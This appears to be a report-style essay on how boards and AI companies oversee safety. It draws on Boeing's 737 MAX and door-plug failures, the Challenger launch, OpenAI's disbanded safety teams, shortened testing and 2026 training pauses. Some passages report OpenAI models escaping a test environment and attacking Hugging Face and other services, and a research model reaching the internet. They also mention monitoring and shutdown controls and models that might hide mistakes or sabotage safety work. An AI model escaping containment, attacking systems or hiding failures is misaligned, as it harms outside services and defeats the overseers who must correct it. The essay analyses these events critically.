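Between 2011 and August 2019, Boeing's board had committees for audit, finance, compensation, special programmes, and governance and nominations, but none had a charter that made it responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee handled risk in general, but its yearly compliance updates did not cover airplane safety. According to Zurn, the committee never mentioned "safety" in connection with the MAX from the start of the plane's development until regulators grounded it in 2019. John Briggs, a director who retired in 2011, said the board had no tools to oversee safety.

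The full board had no regular time on its agenda for airplane safety and no schedule for reviewing it. Management had no standing duty to report on the subject, so executives under pressure to deliver the aircraft in effect decided what the board heard about its dangers, and when. What they told the directors was mostly favourable or about strategy.

The shareholders' strongest example was the board's response to the Lion Air crash. The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, wrote to the directors about it roughly a week later. The board held its first call on the crash on 23 November, more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. The crash first appeared on a formal agenda in December, but the papers for that meeting covered profitability and efficiency, not MCAS or the sensor. The audit committee treated the crash as a matter of supply chains, factory disruption and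 legal risk. In February 2019, the month before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, the directors considered their own investigation but postponed it until regulators had finished theirs, or until the board thought one appropriate.

Some of this has an innocent explanation. Accident investigations take months, companies often wait for the official findings, and early reports also pointed to possible problems with Lion Air's maintenance and pilots. Muilenburg had told the directors that the aircraft was safe, and Delaware law protects directors who rely on their officers in good faith. The directors argued that the audit committee had overseen risk and that the FAA had certified the aircraft. Zurn answered that meeting a regulator's requirements does not fulfill a board's own duty of oversight, and that occasional reports at management's discretion do not amount to an oversight system.

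The ruling did not establish that any of these allegations was true. The directors had asked the court to dismiss the case before trial, and a judge deciding such a request must accept the plaintiffs' specific factual allegations and draw reasonable inferences in their favour. No director had testified. Zurn also dismissed parts of the case, including the claims against Boeing's officers and those over Muilenburg's retirement and pay.

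Some of the allegations are much firmer than others. Anyone could read the committee charters, and the account of the agendas came largely from Boeing's own papers, which the shareholders obtained through their legal right to inspect company records. The directors' state of mind is harder to judge, because minutes may leave out things they discussed. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) took the decision as a reminder that boards should oversee safety and document that oversight in records they can give to shareholders. That is sensible advice, but it will make minutes less informative over time, because a board that follows it may have improved its oversight or only its note-taking.

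The parties settled in November 2021 for $237.5 million, and the court approved the deal in February 2022. The directors' insurers paid the money to Boeing, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation safety and to set up an ombudsperson programme for employees' concerns. The sum suggests that the insurers took the risk of losing seriously, but because the case settled, no court decided whether the directors had acted in bad faith.

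### A safety committee, then a missing door plug

By then Boeing had changed its structure. It set up a temporary board committee to review its safety policies in April 2019 and a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee that August. Its engineers began reporting to the chief engineer instead of the managers of each business, and in 2021 it appointed a chief aerospace safety officer. These changes formally addressed most of the shareholders' complaints.

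On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX 9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the US, found that the four bolts that should have held the plug were missing. Workers at Boeing's Renton factory had removed the plug so that others could repair rivets. Nobody recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check the bolts when the plug went back in. In its final report in 2025, the agency blamed Boeing for failing to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. It also criticised the FAA and described problems with Boeing's process for removing parts that went back years.

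In 2018, Pierson had complained about work done out of order in the same factory. The conditions he described were much like those behind the missing bolts, though his warning had little to do with MCAS.

Congress had ordered an expert panel after the crashes, and it was already reviewing Boeing's safety culture when the plug blew out. The panel reported to the FAA in February 2024, after conducting more than 250 interviews and reviewing over 4,000 pages of company documents. It found a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. Boeing had several channels for reporting concerns, but employees were confused about how they worked. Boeing had changed how it managed authorized representatives, which made retaliation harder but still possible. The company replied that it had taken important steps and had more work to do.

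The panel was not investigating the blowout, and one accident can't show that the board's new committee was useless. Directors don't inspect bolts themselves, and the committee may have prevented other failures. But safety information can get stuck at more than one step on its way to the board. The shareholders had complained about the last step, from executives to directors, which a board committee can repair by demanding regular reports. The panel found problems at the first step, where a mechanic or engineer decides whether to tell a manager. If employees keep quiet, or don't record that they have removed a part, the committee's regular reports will leave out the danger.

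### Boeing since the blowout

The FAA capped production of the MAX at 38 aircraft a month in early 2024. Boeing gave safety and quality more weight in bonuses at its commercial division and reported that submissions to its internal reporting system, Speak Up, had risen more than fivefold in the first two months of the year. After a widely publicised accident, such a rise more likely means that employees have become more willing to report problems than that the factory has become more dangerous. A board that treated every increase as bad news would give managers a reason to discourage reports.

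Muilenburg's successor as chief executive, David Calhoun, had been on the board since 2009. When he left in August 2024, Kelly Ortberg, an engineer, replaced him and chose to work from the Seattle area. This partly reversed Boeing's 2001 move of its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago. The shareholders alleged that Boeing had moved to escape its engineers' influence, after a merger with McDonnell Douglas shifted its priorities towards profit. Boeing said at the time that it wanted a headquarters separate from its individual businesses. If the shareholders were right, Boeing is partly a case of hollowing out, because executives lost an informal source of information while the board's formal structure stayed the same. But Briggs's remark suggests that the board's oversight of safety may have been weak all along.

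The evidence from 2025 was mixed. In September the FAA proposed $3.1 million in fines for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague, who held delegated authority, to approve a MAX that the colleague had found non-compliant, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. If that is true, the pressure that representatives reported in 2016 had not ended. But that same month the FAA was satisfied enough with Boeing's progress to give back part of the company's authority to certify individual aircraft, and in October it raised the production cap to 42.

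In November a federal judge dismissed the criminal case over the crashes at the Justice Department's request. In its agreement with the department, Boeing promised to spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality, and to hire a compliance consultant in place of a court-supervised monitor. In December Boeing bought most of Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier whose faulty rivets had led workers to remove the door plug. The purchase gave Boeing more direct control over its fuselages going into 2026, and left fewer problems that its directors could regard as a supplier's responsibility.

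### What Boeing's filings showed before October 2018

Outsiders could not have known about the simulator test, the survey or Pierson's email. But Boeing published its committee charters, and an investor who read all five would have noticed that none mentioned the safety of its aircraft. Delta and Southwest, two of the airlines that flew Boeing's planes, both had board committees with safety in their names.

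Comparing Boeing with airlines makes it look more unusual than it was. Airlines run flights every day and have long treated safety as a subject for the board, while manufacturers tended to leave it to engineers and regulators. Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, had no board committee with safety in its title in 2018 either. The lack of such a committee was therefore a poor guide to which company would build a dangerous aircraft, though it was a good reason to ask who on the board received safety reports and how often.

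Other public documents showed similar signs. The directors' biographies showed that many were politicians or financial executives. Kenneth Duberstein, a lobbyist, had been on the board since 1997 and was its lead director until April 2018. Boeing's annual statements to shareholders showed that executives' yearly bonuses depended on financial measures such as cash flow and earnings. In December 2015 Boeing agreed to pay the FAA $12 million, and up to $24 million more if it failed to improve its compliance, to settle 13 pending or potential cases. Production of the 737 rose from 42 a month in 2014 to 52 a month in 2018.

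These facts were more informative together than separately, because each has an ordinary explanation. Large manufacturers receive fines, successful products need faster production, and most companies paid executives for financial results. But here a company with a recent record of safety violations was speeding up its factory, rewarding executives for generating cash, and giving no board committee written responsibility for the product's safety. An investor could have known all this by the summer of 2018 without inside information, but could not have used it to identify MCAS as a problem or predict a crash.

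Once a company has a safety committee, the committee's charter becomes less informative and the reporting lines matter more. The head of safety may report to the committee directly or through an executive whose bonus depends on deliveries. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee also relies on someone to bring it the test results that would justify halting a release. Outsiders can ask how often a committee meets, whether it sees safety staff without management present, and whether employees can reach it without their manager's permission. In 2018 a Boeing shareholder could have asked similar questions at the company's annual meeting. If Boeing had answered that its audit committee oversaw airplane safety, the shareholder could have checked that committee's charter and found no mention of airplane safety.

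## Safety committees and teams that lose staff, money or authority

Boeing had no board committee for airplane safety until after the 737 MAX crashes. A company can also set up such a committee, or a safety team below board level, and then leave it without the staff, money or authority to do its job.

The most direct way to weaken a safety team is to promise it resources and not deliver them. If a team needs 500 chips for a month to test a new model and gets 50, it must either test far less or take ten months, by which time the company has probably released the model. Board committees more often lack time. Directors who spend a few days a month on a committee and have no staff can read what management sends them but can't check much of it.

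A company can also leave a safety team without a leader. The team keeps working, but nobody senior argues for its budget or objects to a launch on its behalf. Splitting the team among product groups puts each member beside colleagues who have deadlines to meet. Changing who the team reports to can do similar damage if the executive who wants to release a model also decides the budget and promotions of the people who check it.

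Well-run companies also show these signs, because chips are scarce and good leaders take months to hire. The record is fullest for OpenAI, partly because it made an unusually specific promise and partly because reporters follow its staff closely.

### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute, or computing power, is an AI company's main expense.

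Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team who said it never received close to that share. They said its compute came from the ordinary quarterly budget and that executives routinely turned down its requests for more between budgets. The team still published research, including an experiment in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of compute blocked its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that the team's share was about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

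The promise was vague enough for OpenAI to deny having broken it. One of Kahn's sources said the company never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the total in the fourth year. On the last reading, even the *New Yorker*'s figure might have been on schedule. But OpenAI closed the team after ten months, before the later years' shares were due.

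The words "to date" also limited the promise to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power had tripled every year, the full 20% would have been less than 7% of the total in 2024 and less than 1% in 2026. The promise was therefore smaller than it sounded, but it would also have become easier to keep as the company grew.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's chip shortage began. Five said it grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, stopped directing the team, so it lost the only person with enough influence to get it more chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. Depending on which account is right, OpenAI either hollowed out a working team or never gave the team the resources it needed.

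The sources were anonymous, and researchers almost always want more chips than they get. But Leike made the same complaint under his own name, and outsiders can judge the refusals against OpenAI's public promise.

### Three closed teams and a disputed fourth

Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week of May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining members of Superalignment, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the team would become part of broader research efforts. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and said they would emphasize testing models in development over theories about future ones. That is a defensible approach to AI safety, but it differs from the work OpenAI had described as vital ten months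 earlier.

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the world were prepared for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. The newsletter Obsolete reported that the team closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. OpenAI moved the staff to other teams. The company said it supported Brundage's decision to study AI policy outside the industry, but that does not explain why the team closed.

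OpenAI's Mission Alignment team, which promoted the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, lasted from September 2024 until early 2026. It had seven employees, whom the company transferred to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI confirmed the transfers to the technology site TechCrunch, and a spokesperson described the change as a routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company (Ropek, 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*). The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left OpenAI by August. The closure probably did little to reduce model testing, because the team was small and its job was to promote the mission.

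The Preparedness team matters more for releases. It tests whether models could help cause a catastrophe, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its head left the post in April 2025, a change that OpenAI had not announced, according to Obsolete. The next permanent head, Dylan Scandinaro, came from Anthropic in February 2026. The team's rules stayed in force during those ten months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns their oversight to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, so the work did not depend entirely on one person.

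In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI disputed the report in a statement that appears in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A spokesperson said the team still existed and had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for repeating the claim and said the only change was the removal of Scandinaro as the team's head. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when OpenAI issued the denial.

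In both accounts, separate senior people run the work on each kind of danger, and Scandinaro has moved to studying self-improving AI. The accounts differ on whether the remaining staff are still a team. OpenAI's statement named no new head of Preparedness. According to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Brockman said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development".

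*OpenAI Report Card* counts four dissolved teams. It leaves out OpenAI's denial, and it places the Preparedness change before the Hugging Face attack, although the *Financial Times* dated the change after it. The other three closures are certain. Two of them came with a leader's resignation, which suggests that a safety team can close without any hostility to safety. Each of those two teams seems to have depended on one senior person who wanted it, and when that person left, OpenAI closed the team instead of appointing a successor.

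### Safety staff inside research and product teams

OpenAI's reporting lines changed during the same months. The Information reported that in March 2026 Altman told staff he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on fundraising, supply chains and data centres. In July Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced he was leaving. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, the safety teams now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title is vice-president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

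Chen's argument is strong. A safety engineer who works beside the people training a model may notice in the second week that the training rewards it for hiding mistakes. A separate team that receives the finished model a month before launch may miss the problem, or find it when fixing it would mean retraining the model. The Next Web pointed out that a central team's warnings can also be filed and not acted on, because the people who write the assessments are not the people closest to the models.

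An embedded safety engineer, however, often has a manager who wants to finish the product. Many of the Boeing employees who checked designs for the regulator felt undue pressure. After the crashes, Boeing did the opposite of what OpenAI did and stopped having its engineers report to the managers of each business. Dispersing safety staff can also leave nobody to combine their findings. One group might find that a model is fairly good at breaking into computers, and another that it sometimes hides what it is doing. Neither result would necessarily alarm the group that found it, but someone who saw both might want to delay the release.

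A company can get much of the benefit of seating safety engineers with model builders, without the drawback, if the engineers report to a safety chief who sets their pay and can take objections to the board. The structure OpenAI describes for its Preparedness work partly fits this arrangement, since the research leaders all report to Jain. But Jain's teams report to Glaese, who is also responsible for research.

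In August OpenAI slowed work on its next model, Astra, after finding that the model's hacking abilities might have reached the company's "critical" threshold. The company could therefore still stop work under the new arrangement. OpenAI did not say who made the decision, so outsiders can learn little from the slowdown about how much influence the safety staff had.

### The Safety and Security Committee

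OpenAI's board committee on safety gained authority while some of the teams below it were closing. In May 2024 chief executive Sam Altman and three other directors, Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, led the first version, which also included several senior employees. Its job was to make recommendations to the board (Carrier Management, 2024). Altman therefore sat on a committee meant to examine his own decisions. That September OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee that could delay releases (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*). Altman, Taylor and the employees left, Zico Kolter became chair, and Paul Nakasone joined D'Angelo and Seligman. Paul Christiano joined two years later.

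Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI has not published the September 2024 board document that sets out the committee's authority in more detail.

The dispute is about whether the members can do this job part-time. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called it unrealistic to expect part-time directors alone to oversee a company with thousands of employees, and asked for full-time staff and consulting experts. Ten months later, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public evidence that the OpenAI Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation had no chief executive and had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026. It had announced hires for grantmaking and general operations.

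The campaigners also cited Taylor's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*. Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had staff for safety research, and a committee can oversee research without doing any, so the testimony is weaker evidence than it first appears. But "grantmaking organization" is still an odd description of a body whose most important power is to overrule the company on safety.

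The Hugging Face attack illustrates the committee's workload. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident, in which about 1,200 AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A director who spent one minute on each would need 29 weeks of full-time work, so someone has to choose which ones directors see. If the committee has no staff, that person probably works for the company under investigation. The committee also has to handle complaints from employees, such as the letter it received from three dismissed researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

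The audit committees of listed companies also consist of part-time directors, but US law gives them help. The outside auditor reports to them directly, and they can hire their own advisers at the company's expense. OpenAI's committee may have similar support. When OpenAI created the committee, the company said it would consult outside experts, including two former US cybersecurity officials. OpenAI must now also lend the Foundation the people the Foundation reasonably needs, but the agreement that governs this help is not public.

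Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee has some influence. He said it had formally requested a delay twice, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. His account doesn't show whether the committee's members had enough help to find problems that management had missed.

### Safety staff who resign

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 to alert the public to what Coxon saw as irresponsible AI development, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Coxon warned of human extinction and criticised both Anthropic and OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk.

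David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

Robinson's complaint is more informative about a particular company than Coxon's, because the person who writes the safety reports sees both what the testers found and what the company chose to publish. Coxon criticized two companies and the danger of the technology itself, which is weaker evidence that Anthropic's governance has deteriorated. Each account comes from one side, and OpenAI replied in general terms without answering the charge about its culture.

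Salib considered whether the 2024 departures had an innocent explanation, such as that OpenAI no longer needed a team like Superalignment and the team's leaders were trying to stay relevant. He rejected this because Sutskever and Leike could have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable without leaving the company. His argument is strongest for people who explain their objections and have good alternatives inside the firm, and weaker when a rival is recruiting. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024, and Scandinaro later moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. Such moves can weaken safety work at one company and strengthen it at another.

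An observer can conclude that safety staff are fleeing a company only if they leave at a higher rate than their colleagues. Heidecke left OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and so did its head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). But twelve executives had left that year, including the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, according to The Next Web, citing Business Insider.

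### Automated reviews at Meta

A company can also keep a review process but remove most of the people from it. NPR reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) that Meta wanted to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Previously, a product team needed approval from human reviewers before releasing a change to users. Under the plan, the team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases receive an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of risks and requirements. The team would then confirm that it had met the requirements.

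Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, would audit them, and would still use human experts for new and complex issues. Internal documents that NPR had seen showed the company considering automation in more sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people.

Meta's plan could improve oversight if it let the same reviewers spend more time on difficult cases. It could also remove the only person in the process who was not trying to launch the product on time. The number of remaining reviewers and how often the system sends them cases would help show which is happening. Most of these reviews concern privacy and harmful content on social media, so they are at best an indirect sign of how Meta tests its most advanced models.

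### Measuring the resources

The obvious measure is the number of people who work on safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety there remained that August. That would be a severe loss, but the figure is a former employee's estimate and depends on what counts as safety work.

A safety team's headcount can hold steady while its share of a fast-growing company's staff falls. OpenAI had about 700 employees in November 2023 and roughly 4,500 by March 2026 (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy, *OpenAI*, 2026). A team of 25, the size of Superalignment when it closed, would have gone from 3.6% of the company to 0.6% over that period. It would have needed to grow to about 160 people to keep its share.

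Safety staff's share of the workforce can mislead too. If most of the new employees sell software to businesses, the company hasn't necessarily created six times as many dangers to test for. It may be better to compare safety staff with the number of people who build models, or with the number of models the company releases. If ten testers handle two major releases one year and four the next, each release gets half as much of their time, regardless of the company's total headcount.

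All of these counts become harder when a company disperses a team. An outsider could have counted the seven members of Mission Alignment in January 2026. After they were transferred, some may have done similar work under other job titles, and others may have stopped. A company can also enlarge its total by including people who prevent spam or make a chatbot more polite, so a count is useful only if the definition of safety staff stays the same from year to year.

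Computing power is harder for a company to relabel than people, but a team's share of it still depends on which total is used. A team might use 10% of the chips set aside for research but only 2% of all the company's chips, most of which might be used to answer customers' questions. The figure would be more useful if the company separated research on future dangers from the tests that every new model needs before launch, and reported how much computing power the team requested as well as how much it received.

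Outsiders could save a company's careers page every month and calculate what share of the openings are for safety work. A fall from 8% to 2% over a year would be worth asking about, but it might only mean that the company had filled its safety posts. One advertisement can also cover several hires, and some never lead to any. How long a senior post stays empty is easier to interpret, because companies usually announce such appointments. Outsiders could see the ten-month gap at the head of Preparedness, for example.

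AI companies publish very little else about their safety committees and teams. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to state how much funding, staff and access to technology it gives the Safety and Security Committee, in numbers that outsiders can track from year to year.

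## Products released despite safety objections

A safety team with enough staff, chips and access to the board can still be overruled when a product is ready to sell. Overruling it is sometimes right, because a tester can always ask for another month, so the warning sign is in how the company overrules the objection.

### From test to release

Before an AI company releases a model, testers usually look for dangerous abilities and ways around its safeguards. If a tester objects to the launch, a review group weighs the objection, an executive decides, and somebody records the decision and the reasons for it. OpenAI published a similar plan in December 2023. Tong reports in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* that executives would decide whether to release a model and the board could reverse their decisions.

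An objection can fail at any of these steps. Testers may run out of time before they find the problem. The review group may dismiss it. Caputo pointed out that under OpenAI's 2024 rules, the advisory group could recommend doing nothing about a risk that the testing team thought was real. The executive may accept the danger, and a board that never hears of the objection has no reason to step in.

Suppose a tester finds that a new model gives useful instructions for making a toxin in 2 of every 1,000 attempts. In a note copied to the safety committee, the head of research writes that a new filter now blocks those answers. The head of research also records that the tester still objects because nobody has tried the filter in other languages, and that the model will work only in English until someone has. The company has overruled the tester but answered the objection, and anyone who reads the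 note a year later can judge the answer.

The company could also release the model without answering the tester's objection. It could announce a launch date and give the tester until the day before to finish testing. It could demand proof that someone will misuse the model, which nobody can supply in advance. Or it could call the model an update of an old one and skip the review, so there may be no record that anyone objected.

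### The *Challenger* launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed how NASA had decided to launch.

The joints of the shuttle's booster rockets relied on rubber seals, which stiffen in the cold. The day before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, learned that the temperature at lift-off would be about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past one of them. In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, advised against launching with seals colder than 53°F.

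NASA's booster managers disagreed. George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy complained that the new limit might delay the launch until April. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior executive then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol's managers changed the recommendation.

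The managers had some arguments for launching. The engineers could not quantify the danger, and gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Mulloy thought it unreasonable to invent a temperature limit on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. Roger Boisjoly, one of the two engineers, accepted that managers may overrule an engineer once they have heard the case. But he testified that the managers had reversed the burden of proof. Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that night "it was up to us to prove beyond a shadow of a doubt" that they were not. Lund said he did not recognise this reversal until several days later.

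Thiokol faxed NASA a signed recommendation to launch. William Lucas, the director of the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, saw it the next morning. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. The launch director and the two most senior shuttle officials did not know about the dispute. A record of an override is therefore little use if it omits the dissent or doesn't reach the people who could act on it.

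### Releases and the joint safety board

OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began reviewing advanced models in 2021 through a joint Deployment Safety Board. In a 2023 account of its safety policies, Microsoft described a review before a model's first release, triggered when the model passed agreed capability thresholds. The board reviewed GPT-4, among other models.

Microsoft tested GPT-4 with users in India in late 2022, before the joint board had approved it. The episode was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to dismiss Sam Altman a year later, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the model had not been very dangerous but that the company needed to set strong precedents. Under cross-examination, she agreed that, in her "speculative opinion",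 OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

Microsoft ran the test, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's own discipline. Whether Altman told OpenAI's directors about it matters more. Windows Central repeated a press account that Altman attended a board meeting without mentioning the test, and added that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave sworn video testimony that the court heard in May 2026. She said Altman had incorrectly told her that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. AI Directory reports that she made sure the model went through the review anyway. But Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, Piedmont Exedra reported. If Murati and the lawyer meant the same model, they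 disagree about whether it was reviewed.

Murati is the better source because she was there and testified under oath, while a lawyer's contention is not evidence. But she isn't neutral. She now runs a rival AI company, and in the same testimony she accused Altman of "creating chaos" and of telling different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. If her account is right, the review took place only because one executive checked what another had told her.

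### Shorter tests

OpenAI gave about 50 outside experts six months to probe GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI’s red team* (2023). For GPT-4o, released fourteen months later, the *Washington Post* reported that staff squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date, and that OpenAI planned the launch party before it knew the results. In that report, an OpenAI representative said the Preparedness team had the full support of top executives. The company denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff.

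The six months were for testing by outside experts and the one week was for a new set of internal tests, so comparing the two figures is misleading. OpenAI also used more than 70 outside experts on GPT-4o, which was not much more capable than GPT-4. Nobody has shown that the hurried tests missed a serious danger. The worry is what would have happened if testers had found one late in the week, when the launch date was already fixed and the party arranged.

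In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, down from months previously. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. That is plausible, because a computer can run 10,000 prompts overnight, but automated tests mostly find the kinds of problems that someone has already thought of.

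Most of the testers who spoke to Sherwood News in late 2024 thought OpenAI took safety seriously and found its process robust.

### Models released before their safety reports

OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023) called the system card "unusually explicit" and described how specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons examined early versions of the model. Several later models came out well before their system cards or never had one.

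| Model | Release | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Same day | None needed |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 2024 | About 12 weeks later | Gave a summary of its risk ratings at launch |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | About 3 weeks later | The first version was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None | It was not a frontier model |
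| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About 6 weeks later | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

Google may have finished testing Gemini 2.5 Pro before anyone outside the company used it, and then taken three weeks to write its report. But until a report is published, outsiders have to take the company's word that the tests were finished before release, and by the time they can point out a gap in the tests, the public has been using the model for weeks.

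Google's explanation that the model was experimental is weaker than it sounds, because the public could already use it and therefore misuse it. Google's first report was short and gave little detail about tests for severe dangers. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 is more reasonable, because a model less capable than ones already on the market probably adds little danger. It would be more convincing if OpenAI had defined "frontier model" in advance instead of deciding case by case which releases needed a report.

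xAI had the longest gap of 2025 in the table. Its adviser's assurance may well have been true, but nobody outside could check it until the results appeared.

Reporting promptly can also lead to a dispute. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026, it rated the model's hacking abilities "high" under its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required models with this rating to have safeguards against deception and sabotage of safety work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant the rule only for models that could also work alone for long periods, and that it had complied with the law. Outsiders could dispute the release only because OpenAI had published its rating and its reasoning.

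### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI stopped or slowed its own work several times in 2026. In July, it disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had let some staff use a model built for long tasks, found failures its tests had missed, and paused access until it added new tests and monitoring.

The models behind the Hugging Face attack also hacked four other services, which OpenAI had not named, according to Fortune (2026). In August, after the attack and the first warnings about its next model, Astra, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the pause covered reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the latest models it planned to release. The largest planned run and much of the work on Astra stayed on hold after the two weeks.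 Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the slowdown possibly the first public case of a leading company holding back a model because of cyber risk.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI rated its Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards before release and has since released Astra models to the public.

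OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that a model must now pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Frontier training now runs without internet access. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), research jobs stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds.

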